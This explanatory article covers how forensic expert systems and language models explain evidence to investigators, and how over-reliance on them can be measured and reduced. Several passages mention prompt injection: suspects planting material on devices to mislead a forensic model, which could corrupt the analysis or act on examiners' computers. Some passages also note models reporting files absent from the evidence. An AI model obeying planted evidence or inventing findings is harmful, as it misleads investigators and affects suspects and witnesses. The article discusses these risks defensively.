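# How AI expert systems explain evidence to investigators, and how to measure and reduce over-reliance

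## What these systems do and who relies on them

An expert system is software that draws conclusions in a specialist field from stored knowledge. The term once meant a program built from hand-written rules, but here it also covers language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and programs that combine the two. Police forces and forensic laboratories use these systems to interpret technical evidence, such as the contents of a seized phone or the internal structure of a video file, and to explain the results in plain language. The main readers of these explanations are investigators, who act on the evidence but have no technical training in interpreting it. Forensic examiners have that training and can reach an opinion without the software.

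The arrangement works well when the system is right, but when it is wrong, much depends on whether the investigator notices. Psychologists have studied since the 1990s why people working with automated aids often miss the aids' errors.

### Authenticating a video

Suppose a witness emails a detective a clip of a fight outside a bar, and the detective needs to know whether the file came straight from a phone camera or was edited first. Watching the clip may not reveal an edit, because a careful cut can be invisible. The file's structure holds more evidence. A video file wraps its pictures and sound in a container, a tree of labelled blocks called atoms. In the common MP4 and MOV formats, the `ftyp` atom declares the file type, `moov` holds the timing and structure, and `mdat` holds the pictures and sound. The standard gives manufacturers a lot of freedom in how they fill the tree, so different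 phones produce different trees, and editing programs leave their own marks on them.

Magnet Verify, a commercial product, uses these differences. According to Magnet Forensics' *Media Forensics* page, it compares a file's structure with a reference library of more than 130,000 entries. It also tests the metadata, meaning the dates, places and camera names stored with the recording. These checks produce over 50 data points, too many for most detectives to interpret. Its automated analysis feature therefore follows a decision tree through the test results and prints a short summary. The example in Magnet Forensics' *Making media authentication easier to understand with automated analysis* reports "strong support the submitted file is not camera original", but only "support" that CapCut, a video editor, last encoded it. Users can view the path through the tree and the tests that contributed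 to the result.

*Efficient video integrity analysis through container characterization* (Yang, Baracchi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of such a path. The researchers used videos from 34 phones, altered copies of them with five programs, and trained a decision tree to separate untouched files from altered ones. The tree could recognise iPhone videos with dates changed in ExifTool, a metadata editor, by checking only whether the file had an entry at `moov/udta/XMP_`. A sample tree for the general task needed at most four checks. The researchers tested each phone with a tree trained without that phone's videos, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on untouched files and on altered files) was 98.5%.

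It helps to distinguish the finding, the conclusion and the explanation, because a one-sentence result combines them. The finding is that this file has an `XMP_` entry in that place, which anyone with a suitable viewer can confirm. The conclusion is that someone altered the file with ExifTool. Drawing that conclusion from the finding requires knowing what phones write by themselves and what editing programs add. The explanation is the reason the system gives the user for its conclusion.

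A correct finding can lead to a wrong conclusion. Yang and colleagues had only one Sony phone in their collection, so when they tested the tree on it, the tree had no other Sony files to learn from, and accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The tree was right about which atoms were present or absent, so an explanation listing them would have been accurate. But it would have omitted the most important fact, that the training data contained no Sony files.

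Even a correct conclusion about a file's origin does not by itself tell a detective whether the video shows what really happened. In the 2020 article *Digital Video Source Authentication*, Epstein, Bruehs and colleagues, an FBI scientist and three employees of the company behind an early tool of this kind, describe tracing a file to an iPhone 6S and then to WhatsApp. A clip that has passed through a messaging app may no longer be the file that the camera wrote, but it may still show exactly what happened. Conversely, a camera original can show a scripted scene, as the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) notes in its *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication*. Epstein and colleagues give the example of an unedited video that seems to show a celebrity with someone other than their spouse. An examiner cannot tell from the file's structure whether the person is the celebrity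 or a look-alike.

### Who can check what

An examiner who receives the bar clip can test the software's sentence in several ways. SWGDE advises comparing the file with a sample video recorded on the alleged phone, or on one of the same make and model. The examiner should read the metadata with more than one program, check the picture for inconsistent shadows and lighting, and never rely on a single analysis. The report then lists the observations and what each one signifies, explains any that conflict with the opinion, and states the opinion with its technical grounds and its strength: consistent with an original, inconsistent with one, or inconclusive. A second person with comparable training reviews the work. Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026), in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, describe a similar workflow and warn that metadata is easy to strip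 or alter.

The detective can do little of this. Opening the decision path brings up test results and atom names, but a detective cannot tell whether that model of phone normally writes those atoms. The detective does know the case, such as who sent the clip, through which app, whether the phone is still available, and whether another camera covered the street. If the witness swears that the clip never went through an editor and the software identifies CapCut, the discrepancy justifies a phone call. Such checks require no knowledge of containers, but they catch only errors that conflict with something the detective already knows.

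Prosecutors are in much the same position. Magnet Forensics' *Authenticity on trial* proposes that they use Verify's findings to explain to courts how the authentication worked, without becoming forensic experts, while expert witnesses explain the method. A prosecutor can make sure that a qualified witness vouches for the result and that nobody has presented "support" as "proof", but cannot judge the technical merits.

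The court is the last to rely on these systems. Biedermann and Lau (2024), in *Decisionalizing the problem of reliance on expert and machine evidence*, treat reliance as a decision that a judge or juror must make without repeating the expert's work. The process remains partly a black box to the judge or juror, even if the expert finds it transparent. Biedermann and Lau separate this decision from admissibility, which is whether the law allows the evidence, and from the verdict. A juror can take into account a report that the defendant left a mark on the murder weapon without concluding that the defendant is the murderer. Their analysis concerns courts, but the detective with the clip faces the same decision earlier and with less help, since no opposing lawyer is there to question the software when a detective drops a lead.

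Vendors want investigators to make more of these decisions themselves. Magnet Forensics says investigators and prosecutors can assess a file's authenticity "without needing deep technical expertise", though it also calls examiners essential. Cellebrite, which sells tools for extracting and analysing phone data, says the old routine of sending evidence to an expert and waiting "can no longer stand". The vendors are responding to a real pressure, since devices hold hundreds of thousands of messages and images and budgets for examiners have not grown to match.

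### Four roles for a language model

Verify's automated analysis uses a decision tree, so the same file should always produce the same result. Language models handle a far wider range of material and are less predictable. How far a user can check a language model depends on its role. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles, in order of increasing autonomy: front end, triage and summary, interpretation, and autonomous agent.

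A front end turns a plain-language request, such as "find the videos recorded on Friday night", into a command for an existing forensic tool and relays the tool's output. The tool does the forensic work. Anyone who knows the tool can read the command, check whether it matches the request, and run it again.

For triage and summary, the model condenses large volumes of chat logs or file listings into something a person can read. Magnet Forensics (2026) announced one such tool, Intelligent Insights, in April. Among its features, an investigator can type a question and receive a summary and key findings with links to the source evidence. The company describes the output as leads and leaves conclusions to people. An investigator can follow a link in a minute without special skill, but has to read the original messages to find out whether the summary left out one that clears the suspect.

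Interpretation goes further than triage: the model reasons about what the material means. It might link a nickname to a phone number or rebuild a timeline. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) tested a system on the border between the two. The model extracted names, email addresses and similar items from a phone's databases and cleaned them up. Each item carried an identifier linking it to its exact database row. The model produced 42 items from 2,000 rows, and 40 were correct.

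One of the paper's examples shows how those identifiers help people catch errors. The database row contains the address heisenbergercarro@gmail.com, but the cleaned-up entry reads heisenbergcarro@gmail.com, with a confidence score of 10 out of 10. The error may be the model's or a typo in the paper, but anyone who opens the row can see it. The identifiers don't help people find items that the model never extracted. The paper reports 100% recall (the share of relevant items found), but this score is based on the assumption that the model missed none.

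An autonomous agent plans the analysis itself, calls tools, and decides what to do next. Cellebrite's Genesis, one such agent, has been generally available to state and local agencies in North America since June. According to Cellebrite (2026), more than 800 users and 300 agencies used it on active cases during early access. One sheriff's office loaded three suspects' devices, and Genesis found 16 previously unidentified victims within 15 minutes. The office estimated that the same work would have taken two weeks by hand.

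Results like that make a strong case for using the tool but also show why checking it is hard. Genesis links its outputs to the source evidence, so a user can confirm that a reported message exists. To judge the whole analysis, the user would also have to know which searches the agent never ran, and finding that out thoroughly could take much of the two weeks. A lab director quoted by Cellebrite says that the team "still validates everything". The same director credits Genesis with compressing months of work into an hour, so "everything" presumably means everything that Genesis reported. In August, Cellebrite described another feature that examines databases ordinary tools do not parse, including data sources "not fully understood". An examiner may have no second tool to check those results against.

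The more autonomous a system is, the more time and skill a user tends to need to check its answers, from rereading one command to redoing an investigation. Good source links make whatever the system reports easier to check. The risks also depend on the system's permissions. Breitinger and colleagues observe that a model that can only read evidence can at worst corrupt the analysis, while one that can write files or reach the network can also act on the examiner's own computers.

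### Automation bias and over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output with too little checking. The concept comes from research in aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues replace vigilant searching and lead to two types of error. A commission error is following the automation when it is wrong. For example, Verify reports strong support that a genuine clip is not camera original, and the detective disregards a truthful witness. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation raised no alarm. For example, forty seconds are missing from the clip, but the software detects no signs of manipulation, and the detective never asks why the clock on the wall jumps.

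Missed edits of this sort are a realistic worry. When Yang and colleagues passed their videos through Facebook, TikTok, Weibo and YouTube, the platforms rebuilt the file containers and removed most of the traces. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 80%, and the method classed many altered videos as pristine. "No signs of manipulation" means only that the tests found none, but a busy reader can easily take it to mean that the video is unaltered.

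*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports an experiment that compared people's performance on identical events with and without an automated aid. The presence of the aid, rather than general complacency, accounted for the omission errors (events people missed). But people with the aid did modestly better when it worked properly, so removing it would also lose that benefit.

Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is a habit, whereas over-reliance occurs only in particular cases where the system has erred, so a detective who never checks results does not over-rely until one is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these behaviours, uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference.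 A detective who accepts every result from a system that is right 95 times in 100 will have a good record but won't meet that standard, because accepting the five wrong results along with the rest shows no ability to tell them apart.

Under-reliance gets less attention in police work but does comparable damage, for instance when a detective ignores a correct warning and builds a case on a doctored clip. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. It lists earlier errors by the machine and people's inflated view of their own ability among the causes of disuse. It also separates reliance from trust. A detective, for example, may distrust the software and follow it anyway because the laboratory has a six-month queue.

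An explanation is supposed to help with both failures by giving the investigator grounds for accepting or rejecting a result. The main difficulty is that judging those grounds takes much of the knowledge the investigator lacks. If the explanation is that a file contains an atom not found in camera originals from that phone, an examiner can ask how many files from that phone the reference library holds, but the detective learns only that there is a reason. The people who most need an explanation are therefore the least able to tell whether it is good. Language models probably make this harder because, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes, they give advice across many fields in one consistent voice, so their tone doesn't show where their knowledge is limited.

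Tests of the software alone do not measure this problem. Magnet Forensics' *Evaluating the use of a novel expert system* reports that the company's system outperformed a human by 22% at interpreting authentication results, but this figure does not cover what investigators do with the system's answers. Three graduate students at Arizona State University built Legal Laysplainer to explain digital evidence to judges, lawyers and police. It draws on a library of vetted legal and forensic documents, and a second language model scores its explanations for stability, readability and fidelity to the sources. When ASU News' *Digital crimes leave data trails* described the project, the students still hoped to run studies with human readers.

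Vendors can fairly reply that examiners are still available and that anyone qualified can read the technical detail. But this safeguard works only if somebody sends the file to an examiner. Often the detective decides whether to do so, based on whether the result looks wrong, and a detective who cannot read the evidence will seldom notice when it is.

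## What the system has to know

Any file viewer can list the atoms in the bar clip. To draw a conclusion from that list, the software needs a knowledge base, which contains the rules, reference data, error rates and limits it reasons from. Gaps in it are hard to notice because the program usually still runs and prints a sentence. A detective may read the same "strong support" whether the system compared the clip with four hundred videos from that model of phone or with none.

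### From findings to conclusions

Interpretation rules link a finding to its meaning. For example, a rule might be that an `XMP_` entry in a certain place means someone changed the file with ExifTool. Without rules, the system can only list atoms, which doesn't help a detective. An overly broad rule is worse because it can mislead the detective. Yang and colleagues could rely on the `XMP_` entry because they were separating untouched iPhone videos from copies altered with ExifTool. Adobe's editing programs also write XMP data, so a system that applied the rule to every video would sometimes name the wrong program.

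The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to collect interpretations of this kind in its searchable *Digital Forensics Artifact Catalog*. Artifacts are the traces that software leaves on a device. Practitioners submit the entries, and the catalogue relies on the field's general acceptance of what each artifact means. It became public in summer 2026, according to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 12 2026* (2026). White and Snelick (2026) describe a way for practitioners to pool their knowledge where the catalogue has a gap.

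Rules about what phones normally write depend on reference data, meaning files from known devices and programs. When those data lack similar files, an original can look like an altered file, as happened with the one Sony phone in Yang and colleagues' collection. A library's usefulness in a case depends on how many of its files come from the same model of phone, running the same software, and reached the library by the same route as the clip. Vendors advertise a library's total size, but one with 130,000 files may have only two that meet these conditions.

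The system also needs to know how common a feature is. Suppose every video exported from CapCut contains a certain atom. If a third of untouched phone videos contain it too, the atom is only weak evidence of CapCut. The count has to come from the relevant population, which here might be phone videos sent through the same messaging app. Reference libraries rarely supply such counts, because the people who build them try to cover many devices, and a rare phone may contribute as many files as a popular one. The system needs sound counts to calculate a likelihood ratio. Otherwise it can only report that the file is "consistent with" editing, which may also be true of thousands of unedited files.

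### Errors, rival explanations and limits

Each test in the system needs an error rate, and long professional experience is a poor substitute for one. American firearms examiners have testified for over a century that they can match a bullet to a particular gun. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the evidence and found only one well-designed study of how often examiners are wrong. Its results allowed for a false match in as many as 1 in 46 cases. *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and uses a fictional examiner who claims an error rate of zero. Firearms matching would easily have met the standard of general acceptance, which NIST's catalogue uses. That standard is a reasonable way to decide what an artifact probably means, but it doesn't measure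 how often that reading is wrong.

The system also needs error rates to resolve conflicts between its own checks. If one check indicates that a file is an original and another that it came from CapCut, the system has to compare how often each check fails on similar files. For the bar clip, those might be videos that have also passed through WhatsApp.

A system that has only one explanation will tend to apply it to every oddity. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* tells examiners to set out competing propositions before they start, such as "the image is authentic" and "the image is not authentic". Those two are a bare minimum, because a file can differ from known originals for several reasons. Someone may have cut out a punch or trimmed the first ten seconds to save data, or the file may have come through a messaging app or from a phone with new software. A detective would act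 differently on each, so a system that offers only "original" and "edited" leaves out most of what the detective needs.

The knowledge base should also record the questions that the method cannot answer. SWGDE leaves questions about a scene's events and location to a separate examination. It also warns that a skilled person can alter a single still image without leaving traces an examiner would detect. A failure to link a picture to a particular camera does not rule that camera out. A decision tree cannot overstep these limits, because it returns only the results its designers gave it. A language model will often generate an answer to whatever question the user types, so its designers have to build the limits in.

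Suspects can also plant material on their devices to mislead the model, as Breitinger and colleagues demonstrated.

### SOLVE-IT, a catalogue of weaknesses

Much of what can go wrong in digital forensics is already public, but it is scattered across papers and blog posts that few practitioners read. In *SOLVE-IT*, Hargreaves, van Beek and Casey (2025) set out to gather it in one open knowledge base, modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of computer attackers' methods.

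SOLVE-IT has four levels. An objective is a goal of an investigation, such as acquiring data. A technique is a way to achieve it, such as copying a whole disk. Each technique has a list of weaknesses, and each weakness has a list of mitigations, which are steps that prevent the error or make it less likely. Contributors also mark what kind of error each weakness can cause. A weakness may leave the results incomplete, present something that never existed, link an item to the wrong person or place, alter or corrupt data, or lead to a wrong interpretation.

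The entry for examining chat apps, T1072 in the original numbering, lists 18 weaknesses, for example. One, W1090, is recovering a message with incorrect metadata, such as the wrong time. This happened after the move from iOS 10 to iOS 11, when Apple began storing message times at a higher resolution, but only for new messages. Some forensic tools initially misread the new times, and an investigator relying on one of those tools could have placed a threat on the wrong day.

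The entry gives five mitigations for W1090:

- run a second tool and compare the results
- check the relevant messages by hand
- test the tool's message extraction beforehand
- compare the messages with the service provider's records
- compare them with the phone of another person in the conversation

The last two require no knowledge of databases, and a detective can often arrange them more easily than an examiner can. This entry, attached to an expert system's answer, would give the detective something useful to do, unlike a bare warning that "timestamps may be inaccurate".

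Other weaknesses need different remedies. Weakness W1085 is a tool's failure to report messages that are still on the phone. In version 2.22.11.82, WhatsApp renamed a database table from `messages` to `message`, and a tool that kept looking for the old name would have missed the messages in that table. Checking the reported messages by hand does not reveal this error, because the missing ones are not in the report. Hargreaves and colleagues make the same point about lost files. Nobody can search a large file system by hand to prove that the software overlooked nothing, yet laboratories often treat manual checks, tool testing and comparison between tools as interchangeable safeguards.

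Some entries in effect record alternative explanations for evidence. File carving, for example, recovers files from the raw contents of a disk or USB stick without using its index. One recorded weakness is that the software may attribute a recovered file to the current file system when it belongs to an earlier one. An incriminating picture on a second-hand USB stick could therefore date from before the suspect owned the stick. The linked mitigation is to estimate which file system a fragment came from, based on how the data are arranged on the storage device.

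SOLVE-IT is growing quickly but remains unfinished. The first version had 104 techniques. DFRWS, the non-profit organisation that supports the project, counted 134 techniques, 236 weaknesses and 181 mitigations in its *SOLVE-IT Alpha Release v0.2025.09* (2025), and SOLVE-IT's *AI Applicability Report* counted 178 techniques in March 2026. Forensic Focus noted a further update in October. Only 57 of the 134 techniques in the September 2025 release had detailed content. An empty list of weaknesses therefore often means that nobody has written the entry yet, and software that treats it as "no known weaknesses" would give investigators unwarranted reassurance.

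Each entry is a structured text file, so programs can use the catalogue directly. One script takes the list of techniques used in an investigation and returns every recorded weakness, with its mitigations, for the examiner to review. Language models can query SOLVE-IT through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. If a detective asks how far to trust the times on a set of messages, the model can request the chat entry, retrieve the text of W1090, and cite that identifier in its answer. Anyone can then check the answer against the entry. A laboratory can also add its own material with SOLVE-IT-X, an extension that DFRWS (2026) taught at a workshop.

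The published format of the SOLVE-IT catalogue gives each weakness a description, error types, mitigations and references, but has no field for how often the error occurs. A model can retrieve and list all 18 weaknesses of chat examination, but the list can't be used to identify which ones are worth the detective's time. Anyone who builds an expert system on SOLVE-IT has to add error rates from tests of their own tools.

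### A shared vocabulary for evidence

One forensic tool may label an item "SMS", another "text message", and a third "chat". A program comparing the three outputs does not recognize these as the same thing, although a person would. An ontology solves this by defining the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, in a form that software can process. The Cyber-investigation Analysis Standard Expression (CASE) is an ontology for digital investigations. It builds on the Unified Cyber Ontology (UCO), which covers the wider field of computer security. In CASE, a text message is an `observable:SMSMessage` whichever tool found it, and a copy of a disk is an `observable:Image`.

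Automatic comparison of tools is the main benefit for an expert system. Comparing tools is sometimes the only practical defence against missed evidence, for example in a small laboratory without a testing programme. Hargreaves and colleagues report that inconsistent output currently makes this comparison very difficult. If two tools used CASE, a program could list the messages that only one of them found. Software can also use CASE to test tools, because an earlier dataset, built to provoke errors in forensic tools, comes with correct answers in CASE form that a tool can be scored against.

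CASE also has a class for investigative actions, such as making a copy or running a search. A system can use it to record which tool extracted a message and from which copy of a phone. An examiner who doubts a conclusion can follow those links back to the data.

But a shared vocabulary does not make statements true. If a tool misreads a time, CASE will carry the wrong time in a well-defined field, and the next program will accept it. CASE also provides only general classes and leaves adopters to define the specialised ones. Two laboratories that each define their own terms for the fine structure of a video file will still lack a shared vocabulary for it unless they agree on the definitions.

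### Rules, documents and model weights

A system can hold its knowledge as written rules, as documents it retrieves when someone asks a question, or in the weights of a language model, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The detective might ask whether untouched videos from the witness's phone ever contain a certain atom.

With written rules, an auditor can find the specific line that produced an answer and the date it was written. A trace of the rules that fired can also serve as an explanation. But people have to write new rules whenever phones and apps change, and a new rule can interfere with an old one, so the laboratory should rerun its past test cases after every revision. Azahari and colleagues note that open-source forensic tools regularly need this kind of manual work to stay compatible with new versions of apps. Unfamiliar files are a particular danger for decision trees.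 A list of separate rules may return nothing when none applies, but every path through a tree ends in an answer, so a tree classifies a file even when it comes from an unknown phone.

A retrieval system keeps its knowledge in documents, and a language model reads the relevant passages before it answers. The laboratory can correct a fact by replacing a document, and the next answer can use the new version. The reader can open the cited passage. This gives most of the benefit of written rules with less work, but the search may fetch the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one, without anyone noticing. When nothing in the collection fits, a search usually returns the nearest match. For example, the system can answer a question about this year's phone from last year's manual if the new manual is missing, and the citation will still point to a real passage.

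Knowledge in a model's weights needs no preparation and covers subjects that nobody thought to write down. A model may recognise an obscure app or suggest a cause that the rule-writers missed. But no one can point to where a fact is stored or reliably correct it there, and if the vendor replaces the model, its answers may change in undocumented ways. Models also tend to invent details when they lack information. Breitinger and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models recalled forensic knowledge but failed at multi-step tasks and reported files that were not in the evidence.

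When an answer can decide whether police believe a witness, it is probably best for rules and reference data to produce the conclusion, retrieved documents to supply the background and the known weaknesses, and the model to put the result into plain words. The model's own knowledge can still suggest things to look into, but somebody should check them against the evidence before anyone relies on them.

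### Giving a language model forensic knowledge

Pompedda and colleagues, at NYU Shanghai and several European universities, tested how much difference a supplied document makes. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to act as a juror in a case where a masked robber fires a gun into the floor of a shop. Two days later the police stop the defendant's car and find a 9-mm handgun, and a firearms examiner compares it with the bullet.

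The researchers varied three things. The examiner stated the conclusion in one of seven ways, from "inconclusive" to the strong wording that the US Department of Justice recommends. Half the runs included a cross-examination in which the defence lawyer attacked the method. And in half the runs, the model first received material from PCAST's 2016 report, including the 1 in 46 figure. The researchers ran each of the 28 combinations 200 times, which produced 5,600 verdicts.

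GPT-4o returned 524 guilty verdicts in the 2,800 runs without the report and one in the 2,800 runs with it. Cross-examination had almost the same effect, with 521 guilty verdicts in the runs without it and four in those with it. At least 520 of the 525 convictions therefore came from the 1,400 runs that had neither, where the conviction rate was about 37%. Human mock jurors in the earlier study that this one copied convicted in about half of all cases, and 21% of them convicted even when the examiner's finding was inconclusive, which GPT-4o never did.

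After the main experiment, the researchers wrote 90 true-or-false questions about the PCAST report. GPT-4o answered 55.6% correctly without the report, which is statistically no better than guessing, and 93.3% with it. This suggests that the model could not draw on this knowledge unaided, although a different prompt might have brought out more of it. The model could use a long technical document when given one, and retrieval depends on that ability.

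It is much less clear whether the report made the model a better judge of evidence. Fewer convictions cannot count as greater accuracy, because the case is fictional and has no ground truth about whether the defendant fired the gun. NYU Shanghai's *AI Models Show Promise in Evaluating Complex Forensic Evidence in Legal Contexts* nonetheless presents the result as a substantial improvement. The model was also told to be "a juror" without the report and "an expert juror" with it, so part of the effect may come from the word "expert".

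The model also estimated the probability that the defendant fired the gun, and with the report it gave lower estimates for all seven wordings, including "inconclusive", where the examiner had not claimed a match that the report could undermine. The report may have made the model more sceptical in general without helping it tell weak evidence from strong. To test this, researchers would have to include cases with well-validated evidence and check whether the model still accepted it.

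The result is encouraging for someone building an expert system because it shows that a supplied document can dominate a language model's conclusions. But an outdated or one-sided document could do so too, so choosing what goes into the collection deserves the same review as changing the rules.

### When an update changes the file

Suppose the witness installed a system update a week before filming the fight outside the bar. The reference library holds 40 original videos from that model of phone, all recorded before the update. In every one, the `mdat` atom comes before the `moov` atom. The update reverses the order and adds a small atom inside `moov`. Until now, the library's maintainers have seen that arrangement only in files from a certain editing program.

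The software compares the clip with the 40 originals and finds no match. It then finds a close match among the edited files, reports strong support that the video is not camera original, and names the editing program. Every finding in the explanation is correct. The atoms are in the order it reports, and no original in the library matches the clip. The detective concludes that the witness tampered with the clip and stops returning the witness's calls.

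Versioning would have let the system detect the problem. Each library entry should record the phone's model, its operating system version, the recording app and the date. If the clip's metadata lists version 8 of the operating system and the newest reference file comes from version 7, comparing them reveals the gap. Each result should also record the version of the library and rules that produced it. When the laboratory later adds videos from version 8, it can use these records to find every earlier result that might be wrong and run those files again.

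The system must also be able to answer "unknown" when it lacks the data to judge. This is different from "inconclusive", which means that it had suitable data but the evidence pointed neither way. The system should draw no conclusion about originality unless the library holds enough originals from the same model and system version. Answering "unknown" whenever a file resembles nothing in the library would not work here, because the clip closely resembles the edited files.

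Under this rule, a large share of new clips would come back as "unknown" after a major update, and the examiners' queue would grow. Some files won't include a system version, since messaging apps often strip the metadata. For those files, a conditional answer is more useful than a refusal. The system could report that it has no originals from version 8 and that the clip does not match those from version 7 or earlier. The detective can then ask the witness when the phone was last updated.

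A coverage report would reveal the problem before it affected any case. For each phone, the report lists the system versions in the library, the number of files from each, and the date of the newest file. Someone then has to compare the report with the manufacturers' releases, because the library has no record of versions its maintainers have never seen. On the day version 8 came out, that comparison would show that the library had no files from it.

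Laboratories can automate part of this work for apps. Claij-Swart, Oudsen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically generating digital forensic reference data triggered by mobile application updates*, describe Puma, a program that operates Android apps the way a person would. Because the laboratory knows which messages Puma sent, it knows which messages a forensic tool should find. According to Hansken (2025), the forensic platform used as the test case, the trial ran for six months. The researchers started a new test whenever an app changed. In a conference presentation, Claij (2025) put the time from an update to a bug report at under 24 hours and listed among the benefits a complete record of validated app versions, which is effectively a coverage report.

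According to the presentation, Puma also costs money to develop, and companies often release an update to some users before others, so the version in the laboratory may not be the one on a suspect's phone. The number of versions is another problem. *Resilience of forensic evidence acquisition under database schema drift* (Azahari, Oliveri and Balzarotti, 2026) examined 320 versions of just 20 Android apps, all released between 2022 and 2025. Puma covers apps, but the bar clip depends on the camera software of a particular phone, so to fill that gap in the library, someone has to install the update on the same model and record a few videos.

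## Turning a conclusion into an explanation

The software in the bar case has compared the clip with its library and concluded that the file is not camera original. It now has to explain why to the detective. Some programs take the explanation from a record of the steps they ran. Others compose it afterwards, and it may not match those steps, so reading it may not reveal a mistake in them.

### Tracing the rules

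MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections, could answer two questions about its reasoning, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it answered them.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up the rules that could settle the goal and checked their conditions. When a condition depended on something not yet known, finding it out became a new goal, which MYCIN pursued by trying more rules or asking the doctor. It recorded this process in a history tree, which placed each goal below the rule that needed it and showed which rules had succeeded and why the others had failed.

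MYCIN's WHY command moved up the program's reasoning tree, one rule at a time. In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying. Three of the rule's conditions, on the organism's staining, shape and use of oxygen, already hold. If it is also true that the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the next rule, which uses the family to identify the organism.

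The HOW command moves down the tree, from a conclusion to the rules and answers that support it. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's use of oxygen, it cites Rule 27. When the doctor asks about the staining, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. That reply is useful because it shows the doctor that part of the conclusion rests on information the doctor entered.

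MYCIN's programmers built every rule from a library of 60 components, each with a template for turning it into English. MYCIN could therefore explain a new rule without anyone writing an explanation. The alternative is to store a prepared text beside each part of the program. Swartout points out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that if someone changes the program but forgets to update the text, the program will describe something it no longer does.

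Traces can also be hard for users to understand. Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that becomes poisonous at slightly too high a dose. Its trace included steps such as adding a condition to a list of "reasons of reduction". The program needed these steps for its records, but they would puzzle a doctor. The trace never plainly stated that the program was about to lower the dose.

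### Giving the reason behind a rule

A trace also leaves out the reasons for the rules. Clancey found this a problem when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained none of this, so it could apply the rule correctly but couldn't give a student the reason for it.

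Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because Rule 535 came before Rule 543. The trace would show the order accurately, but a student might look for a medical reason for it.

Clancey found that doctors often could not justify their rules either, or did so slowly and tentatively. He also saw that a false explanation can still help people remember a rule. Medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose, although research had discredited that account.

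The bar clip shows what a reason could add to a rule. The rule alone might be that a file with `moov` before `mdat` did not come straight from this phone. Phones often write `moov`, the index, last because they cannot complete it until the recording stops. Editing programs often put it first so that a video can start playing before it has fully downloaded. Someone who knows this can see that putting `moov` first helps playback, and that a phone manufacturer could choose to do the same.

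Swartout's answer was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the digitalis program itself and recorded its reasons. It started with a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model held facts about causes, such as that low potassium and too much digitalis each make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm. The domain principles were general methods. One was that the program should check for any finding that causes the same danger as the drug, and lower the dose when that finding is present.

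XPLAIN started with the goal of anticipating poisoning and searched the facts for findings that fitted the principle. Low potassium and high calcium both did, so it wrote a check for each. It broke the goals into smaller ones until it reached simple operations such as multiplication, and it saved the tree of decisions. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN found that step in the tree and printed the goal above it, the causal facts that had matched and the resulting action. If the doctor then asked about calcium, it printed a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

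In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares an ordinary expert system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The cake turns out fine, so nobody notices the missing knowledge until the cook has to change the recipe. XPLAIN's approach takes more work because somebody has to write down the causes as well as the rules. A false entry in the domain model would also produce a bad rule and a convincing justification for it.

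Before building XPLAIN, Swartout sat with medical students and doctors while they used the older program and noted their questions. Some were about its methods, others about its reasons, and a few about its vocabulary, such as whether a patient's kidney function counts as "stable" if it is steadily abnormal. XPLAIN did not address questions about vocabulary, but a detective who reads "not camera original" may well ask one first.

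### Arguments and their exceptions

Many rules in police work have exceptions. If a buyer paid for a bicycle and never received it, the seller is probably a fraudster, unless the parcel was lost in the post. The Dutch police have used a system that reasons with such rules since September 2019. It advises people who want to report online trade fraud, of whom there are more than 40,000 a year. Daphne Odekerken, one of its developers, describes it in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues (2023).

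The system has 43 rules and 30 facts that it can ask about. It first extracts whatever facts it can from the person's written account. In an example from *The National Police Lab AI* (Bex, 2023), a buyer has paid for a bicycle that never came, and the seller lives nearby despite claiming to live far away. The system builds an argument for fraud from these facts. It also has counterarguments, such as that the delivery failed or that the buyer has not waited long enough.

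The system first accepts every argument that no other argument attacks. It then rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Any argument left over is undecided.

The system then checks whether the missing answers could change the result. If so, it asks the next relevant question, in an order set by police experts. Otherwise, the result is stable and the system stops asking. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in as many as a billion ways, so the developers use a faster approximate method. This method sometimes treats a stable result as unstable, which may lead to an unnecessary question, but it never treats an unstable result as stable.

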